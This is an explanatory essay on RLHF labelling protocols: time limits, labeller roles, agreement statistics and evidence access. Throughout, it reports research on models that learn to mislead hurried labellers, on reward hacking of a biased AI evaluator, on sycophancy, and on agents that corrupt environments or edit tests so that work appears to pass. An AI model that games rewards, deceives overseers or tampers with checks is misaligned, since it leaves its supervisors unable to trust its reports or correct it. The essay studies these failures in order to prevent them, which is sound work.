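# How to turn a supervisor's considered judgement into reward labels

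## Why "what the supervisor would endorse on reflection" needs a procedure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it wide abilities but also leaves it prone to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful and false passages. Developers therefore collect judgements on the model's outputs and adjust the model until it produces more of what the judges preferred. Each recorded judgement is a label, and the person or AI system that makes it is the labeller. The supervisor is the person or body whose intentions the training should express. For example, the supervisor might be a company's policy team, and the labellers might be contractors whom the team has never met.

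A supervisor usually wants the system to learn something closer to their reflective judgement than to their first impression. Their reflective judgement is the verdict they would endorse after careful thought, with enough time and the relevant information. That verdict is hypothetical, so it can't be used directly in training. A labelling team has to decide whom to ask, how to phrase the question, how long people look at an output, what they may consult and when an answer is final. These rules form a labelling protocol, and two teams serving the same supervisor may produce different labels if their protocols differ.

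### From a label to a behaviour

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes RLHF in four steps. First, labellers rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmlessness. If several people ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the rankings to build a reward model, which assigns a score to any output, including the many that no labeller saw. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the preferences without a separate reward model, but almost everything that matters about the labels still applies.

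A common recipe for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 70 out of 100 labels favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The last step of training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. With a penalty of weight β, the best attainable result multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp(0.85/β). If β = 0.5 and the original model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model gives A about 84% of the time. A weaker penalty raises this percentage. The calculation is the same whether the 70 labels were based on good reasons or on a pleasant tone, so if labels reward answers that merely look good, the model learns to produce such answers.

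Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that can differ. The oracle reward is what the developers truly want. It typically comes from experts, often several, who work without a time limit, and it costs too much for large-scale training. The human reward comes from individual labellers working under time limits, who take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward and has the same weaknesses. In a programming task, the researchers noticed that their labellers checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

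They then gave labellers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Across three set-ups, training raised approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points and barely changed correctness. On the reading task, with one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that labellers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Those figures are in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training set-up unrealistic and very easy to exploit, which may account for a significant part of the findings. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence there for the original claims. The size of the effect is therefore best treated as unknown, but the distinction between the three rewards does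 not depend on these figures.

Other work with different labellers supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an AI evaluator answers questions about each response, and its answers set the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but as training continued it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to pad its responses with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or to repeat its final answer many times. The paper attributes this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever one reads. Stopping training when accuracy on a held-out set peaks avoids the collapse, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's bias. It also requires a set of known correct answers, so a supervisor who turns to labels because no answer key exists cannot use it.

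The cause of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, is less settled. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some sycophantic behaviours grow stronger after RLHF, and the suspected cause is that labels favour answers that agree with the user. The paper also notes that the many published evaluations show where sycophancy appears but don't identify the mechanism that produces it.

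### The verdict a supervisor would reach

If the trouble comes from labels that record first impressions, one remedy is to aim the labels at the supervisor's considered judgement instead. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an early version of this idea in 2014, which he called an approval-directed agent. In his example, an AI named Arthur estimates the rating that a human named Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal, and Hugh never has to actually produce the considered rating.

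*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) illustrates the appeal of approval-directed agents with a comparison from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise a human's eventual evaluation can do well by deceiving or manipulating the human. An approval-directed agent checks each plan against the human's present judgement before acting, and a human who is not yet brainwashed gives the plan "brainwash the human" a poor rating.

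The essay then describes two obstacles. The first is that a useful agent would need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, more than any person could make, so a learned substitute must stand in for the human, and its evaluations may be wrong. The second is that the substitute would share the human's ignorance, so an imitation of Hugh would understand a plan involving unfamiliar physics no better than Hugh does. In RLHF the reward model is the substitute, and it learns about Hugh's considered opinion only from the labels, so Hugh has to consider the plans "at length" during labelling.

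Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, takes the position of a fictional company, Magma, which expects to build extremely powerful AI within a year. His broadest aim is for Magma's systems to pursue what humans would want them to pursue if those humans fully understood what the systems were doing and why, which is close to a reflective target. He concedes that people do not know what they would want if they understood much more than they do, so it is unclear how anyone could check for this property.

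His more workable notion is accurate reinforcement. It means training difficult and valuable behaviour while making sure that every reward is correct, neither mistaken nor manipulated by the AI in training. (Karnofsky uses "supervisor" for the whole human-controlled apparatus that hands out rewards, automated scoring included, which is nearer to a labelling protocol than to the person behind it.) He gives the example of an AI that writes code which seems to work but quietly corrupts the development environment, so that the code appears to perform better than it did. A reward for that code reinforces the search for tricks the reviewers will miss. He lists five ways to get the reward right:

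- Break a hard task into pieces small enough for a reviewer to judge reliably.
- Have one AI argue for an answer and another argue against it, with a human or a third AI as judge.
- Transfer as much as possible of what the AI knows to the people who judge it.
- Use the AI's internal state as evidence, for instance by rewarding it when an examination suggests that it is being honest.
- Put a great deal of time and effort into each reward and aim for very high confidence, which is most practical when the AI can learn from few examples.

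Where errors remain, Karnofsky suggests penalising the hardest-to-detect misbehaviour more severely and occasionally running audits with a hundred times the normal effort. Even perfect rewards would not determine how a system behaves in situations it wasn't trained on.

All five are ways to improve a judgement, but none specifies when the judgement is good enough to count as the supervisor's own. Neither does "considered it at length", which leaves open whether Hugh should think for an hour or a year, and whether he may open a textbook, run a test or phone a colleague. Christiano noted that a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities, so he preferred something like a few hours at a desk under ordinary conditions. That settles the time and surroundings but leaves the other questions open.

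The procedure must also specify a rating scale, as another of his examples shows. Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, the expected rating for driving across is 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rated a fatal crossing far below a needless detour, Arthur might take the detour, even though Hugh's opinion about the bridge hadn't changed.

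How much harm a rough specification does depends on how strongly training exploits the flaws in the ratings. Christiano argued that the errors would be mild, because an apathetic supervisor who rates actions superficially would produce a lackadaisical agent, and people would soon notice. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, however, training exploited one weakness of the evaluator enough to turn it into a style of writing, and the outcome was not lackadaisical. The evaluator was an AI, so the result does not transfer directly to human labellers, but it is a reason not to assume that careless ratings merely produce careless behaviour.

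### A protocol and its settings

A labelling protocol can be written as a function of an item and six settings:

label = protocol(item; time, information, aids, people, wording, revision)

The item is the output, or pair of outputs, being judged. Time is how long the labeller has. Information is what they can look up or test, and aids are help with the judging itself, such as an AI system that points out possible errors. People means who judges, how many judge, and how their verdicts are combined into one label. Wording includes the order of the questions and the answer scale. Revision is the chance to change a label before it becomes final.

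An invented case illustrates the settings. A man with an irregular heartbeat tells a chatbot that he takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks what to take for a sore knee. Answer A is warm and well organised. It recommends a normal dose of ibuprofen, taken with food, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. Answer B is shorter and a little flat. It recommends paracetamol and talking to the pharmacist. Ibuprofen taken with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding, so Answer A contains a serious error, but nothing in its wording reveals it.

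| Setting | Careless protocol | Careful protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Information | The conversation only | A drug-interaction reference |
| Aids | None | An AI critic that lists claims to check |
| People | One labeller without medical training | A pharmacist and a family doctor |
| Wording | "Which answer is more helpful?" | "Could this patient safely follow each answer? Which is better?" |
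| Revision | First click is final | Each may revise after reading the other's reasons |

The careless protocol will probably produce a label for A, and the careful one a label for B. Suppose that over 100 similar pairs, the careless protocol produces 70 labels for the dangerous answer and the careful protocol produces 10. Using the earlier arithmetic, with β = 0.5 and a model that starts out even between the two answers, training on the careless labels yields a system that gives the dangerous answer about 84% of the time, compared with about 1% for the careful labels. Real training is more complicated than a choice between two answers, but only the labels differ between these two calculations.

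The protocols in the table differ in every setting, so the table cannot show which setting made the difference. One setting can have little effect until another changes. A pharmacist might catch the interaction within the first minute, while a lay labeller with forty minutes and no reference might still miss it. The careful protocol takes 80 minutes of professional time and the careless one takes a minute of anyone's, so a team with a budget needs to know how much each setting improves the labels. Two careful protocols might also settle on different answers, with no single reflective judgement behind them.

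### Whose judgement the labeller supplies

The setting called "people" hides a question about what the labellers are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles.

On the extension model, labellers extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They should answer as they think the designers would, and designers who disagree with a label have no reason not to overrule it. On the evidence model, a label is independent evidence that a rational designer must take into account even when it is unwelcome. The evidence may concern a fact (is this answer true?) or what a community believes or prefers (would people here find it offensive?). On the authority model, labellers have some standing to decide how the system should behave because of who they are, for example a representative sample of the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer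 without any claim that the decisions are correct.

Each role has consequences for the design of the protocol:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgements | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare with labels by the designers; measure agreement between labellers | One verdict; disagreement counts as noise |
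| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Measure agreement between labellers | One verdict, usually |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither check fits | Keep the percentage of votes |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither check fits | A question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

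The case for combining labellers' votes into a single verdict on factual questions rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of three labellers is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, and larger groups do better still. By the same arithmetic, if each of three hurried lay labellers has a 70% chance of mistakenly preferring the ibuprofen answer, their majority prefers it about 78% of the time. Extra votes help only when the typical labeller is more likely right than wrong, which depends on the other settings.

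Published projects have differed on whose judgement the labels should reflect. OpenAI's researchers said openly in their 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A team at Anthropic in the same year let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. It also ran a chat channel for hard cases, which Coyne considers slightly self-defeating because the researchers' opinions influenced what was supposed to be independent evidence. Unclear instructions cause a different problem. A labeller told only to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot know whether to apply company policy,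 their own standards or the community's. Labellers will choose differently, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains why they so often disagree.

A supervisor's reflective judgement seems to belong under extension, since the standard is somebody's own opinion, but it changes when designers may overrule a labeller. They may do so freely when the standard is what they think now. When the standard is what they would think after checking, a designer who glances at the ibuprofen answer and marks it as good has only added another quick label, and a pharmacist's objection is a reason to look again. Coyne allows for this by noting that a designer's preferences can refer to a standard outside the designer. If designers want a medical answer to be medically correct, they should recruit people who can judge that, whether or not those people think like designers.

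### Measuring agreement

Checks on labels usually start with agreement, for which there are two common measures. Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

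Suppose two labellers sort the same 100 medical answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Both accept 85 and both reject 5. Each labeller also rejects 5 answers that the other accepts, so percentage agreement is 90%. But each labeller accepts 90 answers, and two people accepting answers at random at that rate would both accept 81% of them and both reject 1%, giving 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each labeller had accepted half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The lower kappa reflects disagreement about which answers to reject, since both labellers rejected only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them rejected. When bad outputs are rare, percentage agreement can be high even if labellers disagree about most of the outputs that at least one of them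 rejects.

Kappa can also measure retest agreement, by comparing labels from two runs of one protocol on the same items, and cross-protocol agreement, by comparing labels from two protocols. It is a suitable test of quality for only some of the roles above, because when labellers represent a divided public, a low kappa may accurately reflect that division.

Neither percentage agreement nor kappa measures whether the labels are right. If two hurried labellers approve all 100 answers, their percentage agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined, because observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Both results would be the same even if one of the answers were dangerous, like the one that recommends ibuprofen.

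## How much time the labeller gets

The most obvious remedy for hurried labels is to give labellers more time, but time also affects cost more directly than any other setting. At one minute each, 10,000 labels take about 167 hours of work, and at five minutes they take 833. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a research project on questions that need thought and research, estimates five hours for a single thorough label. At that rate, 10,000 labels would take 25 people a year. A team therefore needs to know how much accuracy each extra minute adds, but there is less direct evidence on this than one might expect.

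### Four ways to set the time

A cap stops the labeller after a fixed period. For example, the experts in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) had three minutes to score an AI-written abstract and eight minutes to score an AI-written critique, with the elapsed time on the screen. A cap makes the budget predictable because no item can take longer than the limit. Its effect on effort depends on how often people reach it. When Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long passage, their labellers used all three, so many might have kept working without the cap. A one-hour cap would have done little to limit their effort and would have raised the bill.

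A minimum time locks the answer buttons until a set period has passed. This prevents careless instant clicks, but it adds waiting time to every easy item, and the labeller may leave the page open without reading it. *Interrupting the Chain*, a 2026 study of AI-generated disinformation, proposes brief compulsory delays for people reading online but does not test them.

Self-paced labellers decide when they have seen enough, so they can move time from easy items to hard ones. But pay can affect their pace, since people who earn a fixed sum per item earn more by hurrying. Effort can also vary a great deal between people who follow the same instructions. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six scales. The fastest had a median time of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. Reading both stories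 in 108 seconds would require 500 words a minute, about twice the usual adult speed, and leave no time for the ratings. Yet leaving out the fastest person's labels shifted the results about as much as leaving out those of much slower colleagues, so speed alone would have been a poor reason to discard them. Some researchers treat response time as a clue to how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this by comparing times only within each labeller, since people differ in their normal pace.

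The fourth rule is a second look, in which the same person judges the item again hours or days later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) summarises psychological research on why the two judgements may differ. Immediate judgements tend to rely on cues that are easy to notice, such as fluency, while later ones can take account of how the advice turned out. A second look requires at least one more reading and delays the final label. The labeller may also have new information by then. If someone follows a chatbot's recipe and the cake collapses, a longer first look would not have produced the lower rating they give the next day.

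### How long labels take at present

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the quickest of the current examples, 32 professional labellers read short conversations with a chatbot and chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies, or neither. The average choice took just under a minute. Each labeller later watched a replay of their session and explained the choice aloud, which took around five minutes more.

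Longer or harder texts take much more time to label, even when the question is simple. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), labellers took about seven minutes just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately challenging query.

| Task | Time per item | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two short chatbot replies | 56–57 seconds on average; median 47–48 | He and colleagues |
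| Explain that choice aloud afterwards | 4.6–5.1 minutes on average; median 3.5–4.7 | He and colleagues |
| Compare two 450-word stories on six scales | Median 5.2 minutes | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* |
| Choose the better of two long answers | 419 seconds | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
| Choose, and mark good and bad passages | 455 seconds | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* |
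| Judge whether a program is correct | About 9 minutes, under a 10-minute cap | Wen and colleagues |

These times are only roughly comparable. He et al. subtracted pauses longer than 30 seconds from the time for a choice, the study of text spans excluded extreme values, and the story study recorded any time above ten minutes as ten minutes.

How much time extra feedback takes depends on what the labeller has already done. Marking good and bad passages added only 36 seconds, or 9%, presumably because the labellers had to read both answers closely anyway. The researchers also created an extra comparison for each passage that a labeller disliked, which gave them an average of 10.4 comparisons per item instead of one. Nearly all of these were synthetic, so they don't amount to ten independent judgements. The spoken explanations in PersonaJudge, by contrast, took about five times as long as the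 choices they explained.

### The same people at three speeds

None of these projects compares a quick label with a slow one from the same person. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) built a dataset for this comparison in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. In one task, participants answered Fermi questions, which call for a rough estimate, for example of whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They could not look anything up. In the other task, they used a search engine to judge claims by American politicians and journalists. Verdicts from professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact served as the answer key for these claims.

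On a Fermi question, participants had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 to change it, and then another 180. For the political claims, the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants therefore had at most four and a quarter minutes for a Fermi question and eight minutes for a political claim. They could stop early, so some of the "slow" answers took 30 seconds or less.

Every answer was a probability that the statement was true, and the researchers scored it by its squared error:

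error = (stated probability − truth)²

A true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Assigning 80% to a claim gives a squared error of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Answering 50% every time guarantees 0.25. Overconfidence increases the error, so a person who is always 90% sure but right only 70% of the time also averages 0.25.

The researchers collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on 2,379 Fermi questions, and 7,974 judgements from 594 people on 1,769 political claims. Half the participants in each task answered five questions or fewer. The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The researchers had first tried paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but found it hard to design a payment scheme that discouraged both answering 50% to everything and looking up the Fermi answers.

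Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones on average, but by less than the team had expected. Many people started at 50% and grew more confident in either direction with time. Those who started out confident were less likely to change their answer.

The team then tested whether algorithms could predict people's slow answers from mostly quick ones, which would let a developer pay for only a few slow labels. To simulate this, they hid many of the slow answers during training. Light hiding kept the slow answer for 10% of person-question pairs, and heavy hiding kept it for 3%. The errors below are average squared differences between the predicted and actual slow answers, so lower is better.

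| Method | Political claims: none hidden | Light | Heavy | Fermi: none hidden | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use people with similar answers (nearest neighbours) | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Find shared patterns in people's answers (singular value decomposition) | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| Neural network, answers change steadily over time | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
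| Neural network, no such restriction | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Pool all answers to the question, ignoring who gave them (Bayesian regression) | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Know the truth, and predict that everyone gives it with certainty | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
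| Know the truth, and predict people's average answer given that truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

On the political claims, hiding 97% of the slow answers raised the lowest error only from 0.123 to 0.127. But there was little improvement to lose, because even with every slow answer available, the best method's error was only a tenth lower than that of always predicting 50%. On Fermi questions, the best method's error was 29% lower than that baseline with no slow answers hidden and 19% lower with most of them hidden.

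The table is also a weak test of whether a person's quick label predicts their slow one. For about 80% of the test answers, the researchers had removed the same person's quick answer to that question from the training data, to keep training and test data separate. The algorithms therefore had to rely mostly on other people's answers.

The row for a method that predicts the truth with certainty also shows how accurate the slow answers were, because its squared error equals the participants' own. That error was 0.242 on the political claims, so after up to eight minutes with a search engine, participants scored barely better than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25. They usually leaned the right way but were too confident. Always predicting 50% had an error of 0.137 against their slow answers, which implies that those answers were typically about 37 percentage points from 50%.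 If every answer had been exactly that far from 50%, participants would have been 87% confident but right only about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on their stated confidence would learn that overconfidence too.

Evans and colleagues described the dataset as seriously flawed for three reasons. First, quick and slow answers were too similar. The team recommended tasks that need more research and in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer, because people dislike continuing when more work is unlikely to help. Second, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all. The team suggested practice questions, more answers per person and a richer form of answer than a probability. Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 examples, too few for the algorithms to learn much from the wording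 of the questions. A third task, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, attracted too few volunteers for analysis.

Eight minutes is also far less than the five hours in Ought's estimate. The small gain in accuracy is evidence about how much a short search improves on a glance, but we can't tell from it how much an afternoon of research would have added.

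Language models have since made it much easier to use the wording of a question, but predicting an individual's labels remains difficult. He and colleagues gave four language models up to eight of a labeller's past choices and asked them to predict new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With past choices alone, the models were right 48.9% of the time on harmlessness and 50.1% on helpfulness. Adding the labeller's spoken explanations raised these figures to 50.5% and 53.7%. Predictions from the labellers' data did not reliably beat always predicting a person's most common answer. The labellers spent the five minutes explaining their choices after making them, so the explanations gave the models a little more information about each label but did not change it.

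### Three minutes for a long passage

People often cite the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues as a reason to distrust quick labels. Its disputed finding, described earlier, is that RLHF taught a model to win approval without becoming more accurate. The experiment's design also shows what labellers can do under a time limit.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each labeller saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. Labellers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programming task, the labellers were ten students with Python experience, who could write and run their own tests. Each group judged the model's outputs for 250 questions, before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

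| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading; judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming; two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

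The reading labellers were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. In one set-up they were wrong more than half the time afterwards, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. This is less surprising given the length of the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,800 words. Reading that much takes about a quarter of an hour at an ordinary speed, so a labeller could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in three minutes and had to accept much of the argument without checking it.

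Lower effort doesn't explain the extra errors after RLHF, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. No group had a longer time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the limit caused. The answer key for the reading task offers a loose comparison, because three to five people settled each answer without a time limit. But there were also more of them, and they weren't reading a model's argument for one side.

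The main follow-up, the 2026 review by Chandna and colleagues, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model in training. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and used a newer model, RLHF with the general reward raised accuracy on the reading task from 49% to 72%. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check. The review retrained the model only for the reading task with the general reward, and did not repeat the study with human labellers. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as a realistic imitation of labellers who can't check long documents, but their paper does not mention that the passages were missing.

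One of these faults matters for any team considering paying for slow labels, because extra time is wasted if labellers spend it consulting material that the reward model isn't given. The reward model in the table's second row was trained on labels from people who had no time limit and who used information beyond the argument itself. The model was given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could learn only what a correct argument tends to sound like.

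*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the broader worry about approval. More than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF, but on one of its benchmarks they also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). The experiment did not vary how long the evaluators took, so it does not support a specific claim about haste.

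### Experiments that vary the time

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned labellers different amounts of time for preference labels, though two studies of related judgements come close.

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether items were true and whether an AI had written them. The median judgement took 34 seconds. Slower judgements were more accurate than faster ones, both about truth (74.1% compared with 67.3%) and about authorship (56.4% compared with 47.8%). However, participants chose their own pace, so careful people may have been slower and more accurate. Hard items would have the opposite effect, because people tend to spend longer on them and still get more of them wrong. The paper treats the difference as exploratory.

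In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 393 participants either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

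Having 30 minutes instead of 10 substantially improved the essays of people who started without the chatbot, but barely helped those who had it from the beginning. Early access led to better essays when people had 10 minutes and worse ones when they had 30. People with early access and 30 minutes also remembered less of what they had read. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between the groups, so asking labellers whether they had enough time may not be a reliable check.

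Writing an essay is different from comparing two answers, but the result suggests one reason extra time might achieve little in labelling. Labellers almost always start with a finished, fluent AI answer in front of them, much like the participants who had the chatbot from the beginning. A protocol could ask labellers to work out their own answer before seeing the model's output, but no one has tested whether this makes a longer time limit more useful for preference labels.

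### When more time stops helping

More time won't give labellers a fact they have no way to look up or work out, such as the drug interaction in the earlier ibuprofen example. The Fermi task had the same limit by design, since participants could only reason from what they already knew. The next section covers access to references, which changes how much extra time helps.

The same gap in knowledge also determines whether a team should buy one slow label or several quick ones. Suppose a one-minute label is right 70% of the time and a five-minute label is right 80% of the time. Five quick labels cost the same as one slow label, and if the labellers err independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time, so the quick labels are the better choice. But if the answer contains a trap that fools most quick labellers, adding more quick labels makes a wrong majority more likely. The slow label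 is then better, provided five minutes is enough to find the trap.

Fatigue also limits how much time a labeller can usefully spend, because time spent on one item affects the next. Each labeller in PersonaJudge took about six minutes to make and explain a choice, so 100 items took nine or ten hours. The researchers let people stop after every ten items but did not measure how tired they became. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* plots the time per item in the order people worked, and the fastest labeller kept a steady pace. Such a plot can help detect rushing, but a tired person can keep a steady pace while reading less carefully. A team could repeat a few early items near the end of a session to see whether the labels change.

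People may also spend the extra time defending their first impression. In the 2018 data, confident first answers were the least likely to change, which fits this explanation. But people are often confident because the question is easy, and that would explain the result equally well. The design can't separate the two explanations because every participant committed to a quick answer before giving a slow one. He and colleagues acknowledge a similar uncertainty about the spoken explanations in their study, which may partly justify a choice after the fact. Asking for reasons can also have harmful effects, which a later section covers. To measure the value of time without this problem, a team would have to randomly assign people to either the short or the long limit and compare both sets of labels with a trusted answer.

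## What the labeller can look up, test and learn later

Even a lay labeller could find the error in the ibuprofen answer within two minutes if they had a table of drug interactions, so a protocol has to specify what labellers may consult as well as how long they get.

| Access | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources and web search | False claims, invented quotations | Omissions; sources that are wrong or one-sided |
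| Running code or tests | Failures on the inputs someone tries | Failures on other inputs; code written to suit the tests |
| Record of the system's actions | Hidden failures, forbidden steps, work claimed but not done | Actions outside the record; details buried in a long log |
| The system's written reasoning | Stated plans to cheat, lucky guesses | Anything the system does not write down |
| The later outcome | Advice that sounded good and turned out badly | Late harms; what other advice would have led to |

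### Sources and web search

Source-backed labelling began with OpenAI's WebGPT in 2021 and DeepMind's GopherCite in 2022. WebGPT searched the web and collected passages to support its answers, so labellers could check its claims against those passages instead of doing the research themselves. GopherCite supported its answers with word-for-word quotations, and labellers judged separately whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

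AI judges now do some of this checking. In *FACTS Grounding* (2025), a Google benchmark, several AI judges compare a long response with a document supplied in advance. They first reject responses that don't do what the user asked, because otherwise a response could pass by claiming almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports every claim in the remaining responses.

Citations can also mislead people who don't open them. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected human votes on answers from search-equipped models, found that the number of citations influenced people's preferences even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Asking labellers to mark the passage that supports each important claim can reduce this risk.

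Even checking every citation carefully would not catch the ibuprofen error. If Answer A cited an official leaflet for its recommended dose, the leaflet would support the dose, but the answer would still be dangerous because it omits the interaction with apixaban. To find an omission, labellers need to search beyond the sources the system chose, and they need some idea of what to search for. A search engine alone may not be enough, as the overconfident participants in the 2018 study showed.

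### Running code and tests

Tests show what a program does on particular inputs. If a program fails on 2% of inputs, ten random tests have an 18% chance of including a failure, and a hundred have an 87% chance. This assumes that the tests are chosen independently of the program's faults. Training can break that assumption, because a model rewarded for passing a fixed set of tests can learn to handle only those cases.

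Tests that the model has never trained on are therefore more informative than another run of the ones it trained on, but they still cover only what their author thought to check. A program can return the right number every time while deleting a user's files, and a system with access to the test files might change the tests instead of fixing the program. To notice either problem, a labeller needs to know what the system did along the way.

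### A record of what the system did

This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. A labeller who reads only an agent's final report has to trust the agent's account of the work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during internal use of a long-running model that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequences of the model's actions.

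A record is useful only if the agent can't edit it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as accounts where nobody can overwrite a file. The labeller may also miss the crucial error in a log of thousands of lines unless an AI summary or critique points it out.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when labellers see only part of what happened. Let s be everything that happened in one attempt at a task, G(s) its true value to the supervisor, and o the part that the labeller sees. The labeller considers each course of events s′ that could have produced o and gives it a probability, B(s′ | o). The attempt then appears to be worth the average:

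apparent value = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

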